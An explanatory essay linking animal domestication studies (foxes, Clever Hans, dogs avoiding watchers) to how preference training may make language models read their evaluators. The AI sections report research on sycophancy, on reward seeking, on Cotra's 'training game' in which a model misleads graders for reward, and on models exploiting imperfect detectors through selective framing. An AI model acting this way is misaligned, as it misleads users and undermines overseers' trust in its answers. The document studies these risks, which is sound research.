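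They also objected that the tame foxes could have succeeded in the bowl experiment through local enhancement, because they liked hands. Belyaev's programme rewarded foxes for approaching people and hands, and the correct bowl was the one a hand pointed towards. The toy experiments don't answer this objection, because the hand touched the correct toy. An experimenter could test the explanation with a brief point from far away, the stricter cue that researchers later used with wolves.

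In their reply, Hare and Tomasello conceded that there was still little direct evidence from dogs and that most of the support came from the foxes. They suggested that evolution might work in two steps. Selection for a calmer temperament would first lead animals to apply existing abilities to people, and selection could then act directly on differences in those newly useful abilities. They acknowledged having no strong evidence for the second step.

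Belyaev started with farmed foxes, although popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into friendly ones within ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced his animals to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Farmers there associated docility with having more young, and the foxes were already unusually friendly before a promoter sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Belyaev was therefore selecting from existing differences, which helps explain why behaviour changed so quickly.

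Most of this criticism concerns the "domestication syndrome", the idea that breeding for tameness also produces traits such as floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Several of these traits had appeared in foxes in Canada before the experiment began. They also remained uncommon among the tame foxes, 9% of which had curled tails, compared with 1% of the unselected foxes. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but consider the criteria for a domestication trait too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that tameness is the only trait all domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it by definition.

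This dispute weakens the gesture experiments less. The control foxes came from the same farm stock, so friendly Canadian ancestry can't explain why the tame foxes did better. Chance might explain it, since gene frequencies can drift apart in small breeding populations and each treatment had only one population, though breeders brought in foxes from other farms to limit drift. Lord and colleagues also accept that the tame foxes differ genetically in their social development, including the timing of the early period when young foxes form social bonds. The experiments support the claim that breeding for tameness can improve how well an animal responds to human gestures, but establishing this firmly would take several independently bred lines.

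### A horse that read its questioners

Such a skill can also arise without selection across generations. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, tell the time and pick the wrong note out of a chord. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), reports that experienced educators put the horse at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Sceptics suspected tricks involving von Osten's hat, his coat or the hand in his carrot pocket, but skilled animal trainers looked for a signal and found none.

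Pfungst, a psychologist, put up a tent in von Osten's courtyard to keep out distractions. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, alternating between tests in which the questioner knew the number and tests in which nobody present did, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain a difference in the results. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of the 49 in which nobody did.

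Hans's errors are also what one would expect if he was waiting for a signal to stop. In one series, von Osten himself asked the questions. When von Osten knew the number, Hans got all five answers right. When von Osten did not know it, Hans tapped too many times in every case: 14 for an eight, 8 for a four, 9 for a seven, 17 for a ten and 9 for a three.

Pfungst planned to find the signal by blocking one of Hans's senses at a time, beginning with large blinders. The signal turned out to be visual. Hans was responding to slight movements that his questioners did not know they were making. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* gives jerks of the head and the orientation of the body as examples. Von Osten was not cheating, and he did not know what he had taught the horse.

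The questioners were evaluators in the sense used here, because they judged each answer and gave Hans bread, carrot or sugar when it was right. Von Osten meant to reward arithmetic, but as long as he knew the answer, a horse that watched him for the moment to stop tapping would earn the same food as a horse that could add. Watching was also much easier for a horse. In September 1904, before Pfungst published his findings, a writer in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* suggested that Hans had learned to detect when to start and stop tapping.

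Hans's admirers had noticed that he did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer, and decided that he could sense ignorance and lost respect for the person. This explanation credited Hans with more understanding of people than he needed. He only had to detect a movement that came just before a reward, which he could do without knowing that the questioner had a number in mind.

Hans's skill also varied with the questioner. He responded to about 40 people but was dependable at first only with von Osten and one other man, Schillings. He became equally responsive to Pfungst after Pfungst befriended him. These differences could reflect familiarity with each person's movements or just willingness to cooperate. Hans was a domestic animal, so inherited attentiveness to people may have helped him. But no one had bred horses to tap out answers, so he must have learned from his own experience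 to use a questioner's movements in this way.

Handlers can influence dogs in a similar way. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains that a handler who expects to find a target in one place may linger there, or walk faster past places that seem empty. The dog can then respond to the handler as well as the smell. Animal researchers have known about this danger for a century, but in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complains that journals still publish too many studies without proper controls.

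### Forbidden food

Unlike Hans, who earned food by watching a person, a dog that wants to steal food has to work out whether a person is watching it. The dog's task is the closest that animal research comes to evaluation awareness in language models, although the dog can usually see the person.

In 2003 Call and colleagues told dogs not to take a piece of food and then varied how attentive the person was. The dogs were more obedient when the person could see the food. *Canine perspective-taking*, a review by Huber and Lonardo (2023), counts the study among many that show sensitivity to human attention. But a dog could behave this way without any idea of what seeing is, if it had learned that people scold only when their eyes are open.

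Kaminski and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in 2013 by changing the lighting. They tested 28 dogs with the person and the food each either lit or in darkness. Huber and Lonardo give the average share of trials in which dogs stole the food:

| | Food dark | Food lit |
|---|---|---|
| Person dark | 83% | 60% |
| Person lit | 66% | 41% |

Lighting the food cut stealing by 23 to 25 percentage points, which would not be expected if dogs only avoided a person they could see. The researchers concluded that dogs consider whether the person can see the food. In a further comparison, light on the food made dogs hesitate longer before taking it only when a person was in the room, so they weren't just wary of bright places.

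Yet light on the person also reduced stealing, by 17 to 19 points, even though it did not help the person see the food. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, interprets the experiment as showing that dogs decided by whether they could be seen, not by whether they could see the person. The averages suggest that both mattered. They are also consistent with a learned rule, since a pet dog may have learned that people interrupt it more often in lit rooms.

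Dogs seem to be better at hiding sounds than at hiding themselves. In another experiment from 2013, Bräuer and colleagues let dogs reach forbidden food through one of two tunnels. When one tunnel was noisy and the other silent, 87% chose the silent one if the person stayed in the room, compared with 53% if the person left. When one tunnel was transparent and the other opaque, only 52% chose the opaque one with the person present. A dog could choose the silent tunnel based on the noise it heard itself, but to choose the opaque one it had to consider how its approach would look from somewhere else.

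Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Canine perspective taking*, tested dogs with no person present. Each dog first explored a room with two plates of food. From one plate, but not the other, it could see an experimenter chopping carrots behind a gap in the curtains. The experimenter later put sausage on both plates, forbade the dog to eat it and left. A loudspeaker then played either chopping sounds or street noise.

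Of the 36 dogs that heard chopping, 28 went first to the plate that had been out of the person's view. Only 20 of the 37 dogs that heard street noise did so, about what chance would produce. The difference was significant (p = 0.028). The dogs had no face, eyes or posture to respond to, so they had to combine the sound with what they remembered of the room.

Huber and colleagues point out that this does not show what the dogs understood. A dog might have reasoned that the person could see it at one of the plates, or it might have remembered where it had seen the person and avoided that spot because people usually react when they are in sight. The hidden plate was also nearer the sound, so some dogs might have gone there because they associated chopping with food. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because most dogs eat food that doesn't need chopping, but they recommend repeating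 the test with a sound that dogs have never heard.

The largest cross-cultural test found no effect of a watching owner. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, Bräuer, Bender and colleagues tested 164 dogs with their owners in Germany, Vanuatu, Mongolia, Madagascar and Peru. All the dogs hunted, and most had other jobs too. They followed pointing at similar rates in all five countries, from about 59% correct in Vanuatu to 76% in Germany. The results for Vanuatu and Peru were not significantly above chance, but only eight Peruvian dogs had usable trials. The experimenter kept pointing close to the cup until the dog chose, so this was an easy version of the task.

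In the forbidden-food test, the owner put food on the floor, told the dog to leave it and sat down 1.5 metres away with eyes either open or closed. Dogs were just as likely to take the food in both conditions (p = 0.78) and looked at their owners equally often. The German dogs showed the same pattern, so differences in how other cultures keep dogs can't easily explain why the earlier finding didn't appear.

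Bräuer and colleagues attribute their result to owners giving the command less consistently than the trained experimenters did in earlier studies. This is plausible. Each dog had only two trials, and the researchers had to exclude dogs that ate the food before the owner sat down. But they suggested the explanation after seeing the result, and they did not test it by comparing owners with experimenters. If they are right, dogs' sensitivity to open eyes depends a good deal on who gives the command and how.

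### Learned cues or an idea of seeing

A dog that reads cues might have a rule such as "leave the food if the person's eyes are open and pointing this way", and other rules for darkness, barriers and turned backs. A dog that represents seeing would use all these cues to work out whether the person can see the food, then act on that. With four cues and three situations (stealing, begging and obeying, say), the first dog might need 12 separate rules, while the second would need only seven links, four from the cues to the idea of seeing and three from that idea to action. The second dog could also use a new cue in every situation once it understood that the cue affected what people see.

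Success in many different tests is therefore some evidence for the richer explanation. In "guesser–knower" experiments, one person sees where the food is hidden and another doesn't, and then each points to a different container. Dogs have preferred the knower's container even when both people looked in the same direction and only their positions in the room differed. But Huber notes that the knower may have followed the hiding with small movements of the head and eyes. Similar cues misled von Osten's visitors, and they are hard to remove while a real person who knows the answer is present.

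The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a stricter method, the "goggles test". An animal first tries two sets of goggles of different colours, only one of which it can see through. It then meets a person wearing one of the sets. Only the colour shows whether the person can see, and the animal can know what the colour means only by having looked through the goggles itself. Human infants pass a version of this test at 18 months. Chimpanzees have passed a version that involved stealing food, but not a similar one that involved following a person's gaze.

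Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues adapted the method for dogs in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024). They put a transparent screen in one coloured tunnel and an opaque screen in another, and let the dogs find out which was which. When the dogs later wanted to watch the experimenter, 23 of 32 went first to the tunnel they could see through, so most had learned the difference.

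The experimenter then looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket on the dog's side. The dogs' first look followed her gaze on 60% of trials, slightly but significantly above chance. It made no significant difference whether she was looking through the transparent screen or staring at the opaque one.

Another 60 dogs did a version of the test with forbidden food, with the experimenter hidden behind a curtain between the tunnels. They did not prefer the food she couldn't see, but they were slower to steal when she was in the room than when she had left. This suggests that a dog can detect an evaluator's presence and still know very little about what the evaluator can see.

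The dogs' failure has other possible explanations. They could eat both pieces of food and nobody stopped them, so which piece they took first hardly mattered. They may also have thought the curtain would keep the experimenter from interfering. In the gaze test, the experimenter had placed both buckets herself, so a dog might reasonably have expected her to know about the one behind the opaque screen. Lonardo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with the screens in plain view. If dogs then avoided the food the experimenter could see, that would show that the task motivates them, and a second failure with hidden screens would point to a limit in their understanding.

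Such a test would be more decisive if the experimenter also took away the food whenever a dog went first to the plate she could see, as people do in ordinary life. Over many trials, though, the dogs would learn which tunnel was safe, just as Hans learned from von Osten's carrots when to stop tapping. Only each dog's first choice, with screens it had never seen anyone else use, could show that it had worked out the answer from its own experience of looking through them.

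## Why training on approval could favour a model of the judge

Clever Hans learned to watch his questioners because watching them earned him carrots. Preference training also strengthens whatever earns approval, and the formula for its ideal solution shows by how much. Written out in full, the formula is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's starting probability times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

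Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees in 30% of its responses and corrects the user in the other 70%. The reward model scores agreement 0.5 points higher than correction, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4, relative to correction. The weights become 0.30 × 7.4 = 2.2 for agreement and 0.70 for correction, so the trained model agrees about 76% of the time.

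Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 points means raters pick the agreeing response in 62% of comparisons. A fairly mild preference among raters is therefore enough to make a minority response the usual one.

### Agreement without a model of the judge

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens in general. Let A equal 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem gives the change in the rate of agreement as

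Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to carry larger weights than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the expression simplifies to

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among correcting responses. In the example, the increase is 0.21 × 6.4 / 2.9, or about 0.46, which takes agreement from 30% to 76%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same response. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise agreement to only 7%. Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that nearly always gives the same factual answer whatever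 the user believes.

Their second theorem covers weak optimisation, when β is large and training changes the model only slightly. Training then favours whichever of agreement and correction has the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, when β is small, a few responses with very high rewards can matter more than the averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3. Agreement then scores 0.3 on average. With β = 2, training cuts agreement from 30% to about 26%, but with β = 0.25 it raises agreement to about 99%, nearly all of it charming. A third theorem extends the analysis to best-of-N selection, in which developers draw N responses from the unchanged model and show the user the one with the highest score.

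Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create it. For each such pair, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average these over all pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will favour agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11, and the reward model favours correction. They also prove that when raters' choices don't fit the formula, the conclusion still holds as long as the average is far enough from zero compared with the reward model's errors.

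To find out how common such gaps are, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the endorsing responses higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so preference training doesn't push towards agreement everywhere.

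This mechanism doesn't require a model of the judge. To agree with a user, a network has to infer what the user believes, which is a modest kind of reading. But it doesn't have to represent that someone will score the answer, or that a different rater would prefer a different one.

By the same mathematics, the smallest change that stops agreement from rising is to subtract β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. In the example this penalty is 0.5 points, the same as the original gap. Developers would need an automatic detector of agreement to apply it, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes. For instance, if the detector catches only open endorsement, the model might learn to imply agreement through selective framing.

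A model can also learn to agree with people when nobody rewards agreement. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer suggested by another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then tested each model on 512 problems, with two different wrong suggestions per problem.

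Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right only 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion barely changed the models' answers. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so following a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the success rate. The models probably learned to follow suggestions because that was easier than arithmetic, much as watching for a movement was easier for Hans.

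Soubki and colleagues describe the change with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w · Δs].

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, T is the average of s, and w is the factor by which a training step changes the response's probability. The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common when the responses that show it gain probability. The second term covers changes in a given response's trait score, and is zero for visible behaviour because a sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whichever checkpoint wrote it. The equation closely tracked the rise in suggestion-following, although it accounts for changes between checkpoints rather than forecasting them. The experiment resembles the by-product account of the tame foxes, since training for one trait also brought another.

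### When reading the judge pays

A fixed habit stops being the best policy when judges want different things and the model can tell them apart reliably enough. Suppose two types of judge want opposite answers, and a cue in the prompt, such as the user's vocabulary, identifies the type correctly 85% of the time. If the types split 60/40, always giving the majority's answer wins approval 60% of the time, while following the cue wins it 85% of the time. If the types split 95/5, always giving the majority's answer wins approval 95% of the time and following the cue still wins only 85%, so the model does better by ignoring the cue.

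The cue is equally accurate in both cases, but when one type of rater is rare, most cues that point to it are wrong. Among 1,000 raters with a 95/5 split, the cue correctly identifies about 43 of the 50 minority raters and mislabels about 143 of the other 950. A rater with the minority cue has only a 23% chance of belonging to the minority. Following the cue raises approval only if the cue's accuracy is higher than the majority's share of raters. A cue that was right 99% of the time would raise approval even at 95/5, but only by four points.

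A model also learns to switch strategies only if switching earns reward during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this with games in which a familiar key usually works but the agent sometimes needs to try something else. Reinforcement learning generally improved the models' choices, and on new problems it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. But when games rarely called for a switch, training strengthened the default choice and made the models perform worse than before. A model trained on raters who nearly all want the same thing could similarly become less likely to adapt to raters who want something else.

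The same experiments help separate ability from disposition. The models' choices improved, but the models did not get better at updating their beliefs from evidence. They moved away from what an ideal reasoner would believe and towards whatever earned reward. If preference training works similarly, a model may get better at acting on cues about its raters without understanding them more accurately.

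The sharp threshold in the two-rater example depends on the assumption that training finds the single best policy. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a different kind of selection, in which an agent comes to choose each behaviour in a situation as often as people reward it there. Faced with a 95/5 split and no cue, such an agent would give the majority's answer 95% of the time and win approval in 90.5% of cases. If it treated each cue as a separate situation, its approval rate would rise to 92%. This agent would use the cue even where a perfect optimiser would ignore it, so a model that responds to a rare type of rater may not have been strongly rewarded for doing so.

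Real preference training may give a model less reward for reading its evaluators than the example suggests. A standard reward model scores a response using only the prompt and the response. If two raters disagree for reasons that can't be inferred from the prompt, the reward model combines their preferences, and the language model can't gain anything by trying to tell them apart. This situation is likely when paid raters judge answers to prompts that other people wrote.

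But when users rate answers to their own questions, the prompt contains a lot of information about the judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic. A person with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer consistent with it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief. They have not tested the conjecture. If it is right, training on users' ratings should encourage models both to agree with users and to pay attention to who they are.

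A model that follows such cues may still have no general idea of a judge. It could learn hundreds of separate rules, such as adding caveats for users who write like lawyers and keeping answers short for users who write in fragments. A general model of the judge becomes more useful as the number of cues and tasks grows, because it can replace more of these rules. In the same way, a dog that understood seeing would not have to learn a new rule for every barrier.

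### Varied training and the training game

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an early argument that training could favour a model of the judge. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. Developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, and they score its answers against those of people who have watched the footage.

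The developers want a reporter that translates the system's internal information into plain language. They might instead get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Wherever people judge correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so both earn the same reward. But if a thief has fooled the cameras in one of the training examples, people will say the diamond is safe, and the honest reporter will lose reward because only the human simulator matches their answer.

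Cotra extended this argument in 2022 to a model trained with human feedback on many different tasks. People make systematic mistakes when they judge work, so an honest model loses reward whenever an honest answer displeases them. A model that understands how people will judge it can be honest except when misleading them would earn more reward. Cotra called this "playing the training game". *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) cites Cotra's essay for the related idea of a reward seeker.

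Both arguments show that a model of the judge would score well, but not that training will find one. A network could also earn full reward by memorising a good action for every training task. The reason to expect something more general is that the training tasks vary. A rule that works for rating poems doesn't help with debugging code, but working out what the grader wants could help with both.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) treats this mathematically. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An environment here is a set of tasks and the grader that scores them.

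A simpler model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how variety could have this effect. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. Its expected reward is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · l,

where p is the share of attempts that reason about reward, s is their average reward, and l is the average reward of the rest, which rely on local skill at the task. If p is a logistic function of some internal quantity, a small increase in that quantity raises R at the rate p(1 − p)(s − l). Training therefore pushes towards reasoning about reward only if it earns more than local skill does, and the push is weak when such reasoning is rare.

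Suppose the model reasons about reward in one attempt in a thousand, and that attempt earns 0.4 more than the others. The push towards such reasoning is only about 0.0004. Meanwhile the model practises local skill in the other 999 attempts, so l may catch up with s before p has grown much. Now suppose there are 250 environments, and whatever the model learns about this reasoning in one environment carries over fully to the rest. The combined push is about 0.1, while local skill improves no faster than before because it doesn't carry over.

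In the post's simulations, reward-seeking took over once the number of environments passed a critical value. That value was higher when reward-seeking started out rarer, and the relationship was nearly linear on logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis. The result depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as local skill.

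Readers of the post questioned both conditions. They noted that arithmetic also transfers across many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. They also argued that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since a model that knows exactly which tests its program must pass still has to write the program. The post treats reward-seeking and local skill as separate and acknowledges that this is unrealistic.

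Other work supports the general mathematics of selection in training. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar equations for reinforcement learning and concludes that training can discourage strategies that are correct but less general. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an equation of the same type for Reflection's training. The engineers fitted its one constant to a single run, then used measurements from the SFT checkpoint to predict how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at r = 0.79. The equation also predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress particular kinds of misbehaviour. These results make it plausible that selection among starting behaviours explains much of what training produces, but they don't establish that this selection favours a model of the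 judge.

Measurements of reward-seeking are mixed so far. When vigji repeated the method of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, the effect they had reported did not appear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would lead a model to score just as well, and considers it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. A model that wanted developers to deploy it would also have a reason to score well, and so would a model that sincerely wanted to help, if its graders were good. Each could benefit from reading its judge, so the uncertainty is mostly about why a model would use this skill rather than whether it would be useful.

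### How far training resembles breeding

The Price equation describes both domestication and training on approval, so the comparison has a mathematical basis. But the population being selected in training is the set of responses one network might give, rather than a group of animals.

Gradient training can produce a skill faster than breeding can. Breeders choose among whole animals and have to wait for useful variation. Gradient training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of rewarded responses, then adjusts all the weights together. It can shape a particular behaviour much more directly than Belyaev could by choosing which foxes would have kits. Reinforcement learning still depends on variation, because it can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces.

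Direct editing doesn't prevent by-products, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. Soubki and colleagues compare these by-products to the floppy ears and curled tails of Belyaev's foxes. Lord and colleagues' findings make the foxes a poor example. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence for by-products in language models.

Animal researchers try to separate the tendencies a dog inherits from those it learns during its life, but training a language model also merges the two. The same weights store what would be instinct and what would be experience in a dog, and each training step involves both selection and learning. In this respect, preference training is closer to von Osten's teaching of Hans than to Belyaev's breeding of foxes. The closest thing a finished model has to a separate lifetime is a single conversation, in which it can adapt to a user while its weights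 stay fixed.

One advantage of studying language models is that researchers can compare a checkpoint from just before preference training with one from just after, whereas they cannot test the ancestors of today's dogs.

The starting points are even less alike, because wolves' ancestors had no reason to understand human gestures, whereas a base model has already learned about judges from text. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Under the tilting formula, the same reward gap adds far less to agreement that starts out very rare. Two models could therefore go through identical approval training and end up reading their judges very differently because of the text they learned from.

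### Predictions of the selection account

The selection account is the claim that approval training gives models a special skill at reading evaluators, as domestication may have done for dogs. Its five predictions assume that the judges in training differ and that the model can see cues to how they differ.

1. Tuned models read evaluators better than the base models they came from. This is the easiest prediction to satisfy, because tuning also teaches a model to answer questions at all.
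2. The gain comes at the stages of training that use approval. A model should improve more between the SFT checkpoint and the end of preference training than it does from imitation or from practice with a program that checks sums.
3. The gain grows with more approval training. If it appears at once and then stops, the model has more likely learned a format or a willingness to answer.
4. The gain exceeds any gains in other social skills, such as predicting what a character in a story believes, and in non-social skills such as arithmetic. Memory and self-control tests served the same purpose in the comparison of dog and wolf puppies.
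5. The gain is greatest for the kind of evaluator used in training. Training on contractors' choices should improve a model's predictions about contractors more than its predictions about an automated code grader, and training with the code grader should do the reverse. A general improvement in understanding people could explain the first half of this pattern but not the second.

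## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

Comparing a base model with the assistants trained from it is like comparing dogs with their actual ancestor instead of with modern wolves, a surviving relative. If approval training makes models sycophantic, sycophancy should be rare in base models and rise at the preference stage.

In this comparison, a difference in the test can look like an effect of training. Base models continue text instead of replying to anyone, so they have to take conversational tests in an unusual form, just as apes usually took the pointing test from inside a cage.

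### Early disagreement

The first measurements conflicted, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues reported that large base versions of Google's PaLM model were also sycophantic, and that instruction tuning made them more so. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, also in 2023, reran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

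Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues gave a reason to suspect that preference training contributes to sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five leading assistants, then analysed human preference data from Anthropic. Whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training on such preferences would amplify agreement with users, as the tilting formula predicts, but the findings don't show how much the models agreed with users before preference training.

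### Three model families, stage by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every main stage of training in three models whose developers release their checkpoints. The models were SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), Olmo 3, with 7 billion, and Tülu 3, with 8 billion. The Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

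The researchers used three benchmarks:

- SycEval tests whether a model abandons correct answers. The model answers 500 mathematics and 500 medical questions, and another model writes rebuttals that argue for a different answer, some with an invented journal citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
- The opinion benchmark uses the Perez tests. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user would side with them about half the time.
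- ELEPHANT tests responses to personal problems. A judge model records whether a response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the situation.

The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
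| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint already has at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. SFT made a much larger difference than preference training on ELEPHANT. Olmo 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 47% of its coherent answers to advice questions, compared with 84% after SFT and 89% after preference training. Human advisers did so in 19% of their answers.

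A neutral model would score 50% on the opinion benchmark, so the 92% figure overstates how close the SFT models are to the finished ones there. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42 points above it after preference training, so by this measure SFT accounts for 83% of the excess agreement.

ELEPHANT's averages also hide some large changes. Each average covers only four of the seven scores collected on open-ended responses. One omitted score measures how often a model avoids giving direct guidance to users whom readers of an online forum judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised this score by 18 points in Olmo 3 and 16 points in Tülu 3. Over the same stage, the rate at which Olmo 3 accepted these users' framing fell by 17 points. Preference training evidently changed how the models handled these users, even though the average barely moved.

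Olmo 3's score on opinion questions rose most during reinforcement learning, which followed preference training, going from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as using verifiable rewards, which means a program can check the answers. Ettinger and colleagues also used language models to grade general chat during this stage, so the rise may not come from checkable tasks alone. But Soubki and colleagues showed in their arithmetic experiment that a model can learn to follow suggestions even when only correctness earns reward. Olmo 3's ELEPHANT score fell by about a point over the same stage, so the model did not become more sycophantic in every way.

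Yang and colleagues also searched for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with the user and when it gave the other answer. The average difference defines a "sycophancy direction", and they measured how strongly each training example activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The researchers conclude that most exposure to sycophantic material probably happens during SFT.

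The data search is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems. Artificially strengthening the direction in Olmo 3, at the layer used for scoring, raised the model's rated sycophancy by less than one point out of 100. DPO also learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the data's average score matters less than that difference. In all three model families, the chosen responses activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

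The study also can't show how human preferences affect sycophancy, because models produced most or all of the preference judgments. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPT model judged all of Tülu 3's preference pairs. SmolLM3 used a version of the same data. For Olmo 3, a GPT model judged about half the pairs, and most of the rest ranked a large model's response above a small model's. The results are good evidence that preference training isn't needed for sycophancy and often adds little to it. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of training on the choices of people who like being agreed with.

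### How far a suggestion moves a model

A model changes its answer only if a suggestion influences it enough to overcome its confidence in that answer. A user's opinion can therefore influence two models equally but change only the less confident model's answer. Yao and colleagues separated influence from confidence in 13 checkpoints from five lineages: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The models in the main experiments had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

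They showed each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each option. The gap is the model's preference for its own answer over the suggested one:

gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer).

The push is how much the suggestion reduces that preference:

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion.

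A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

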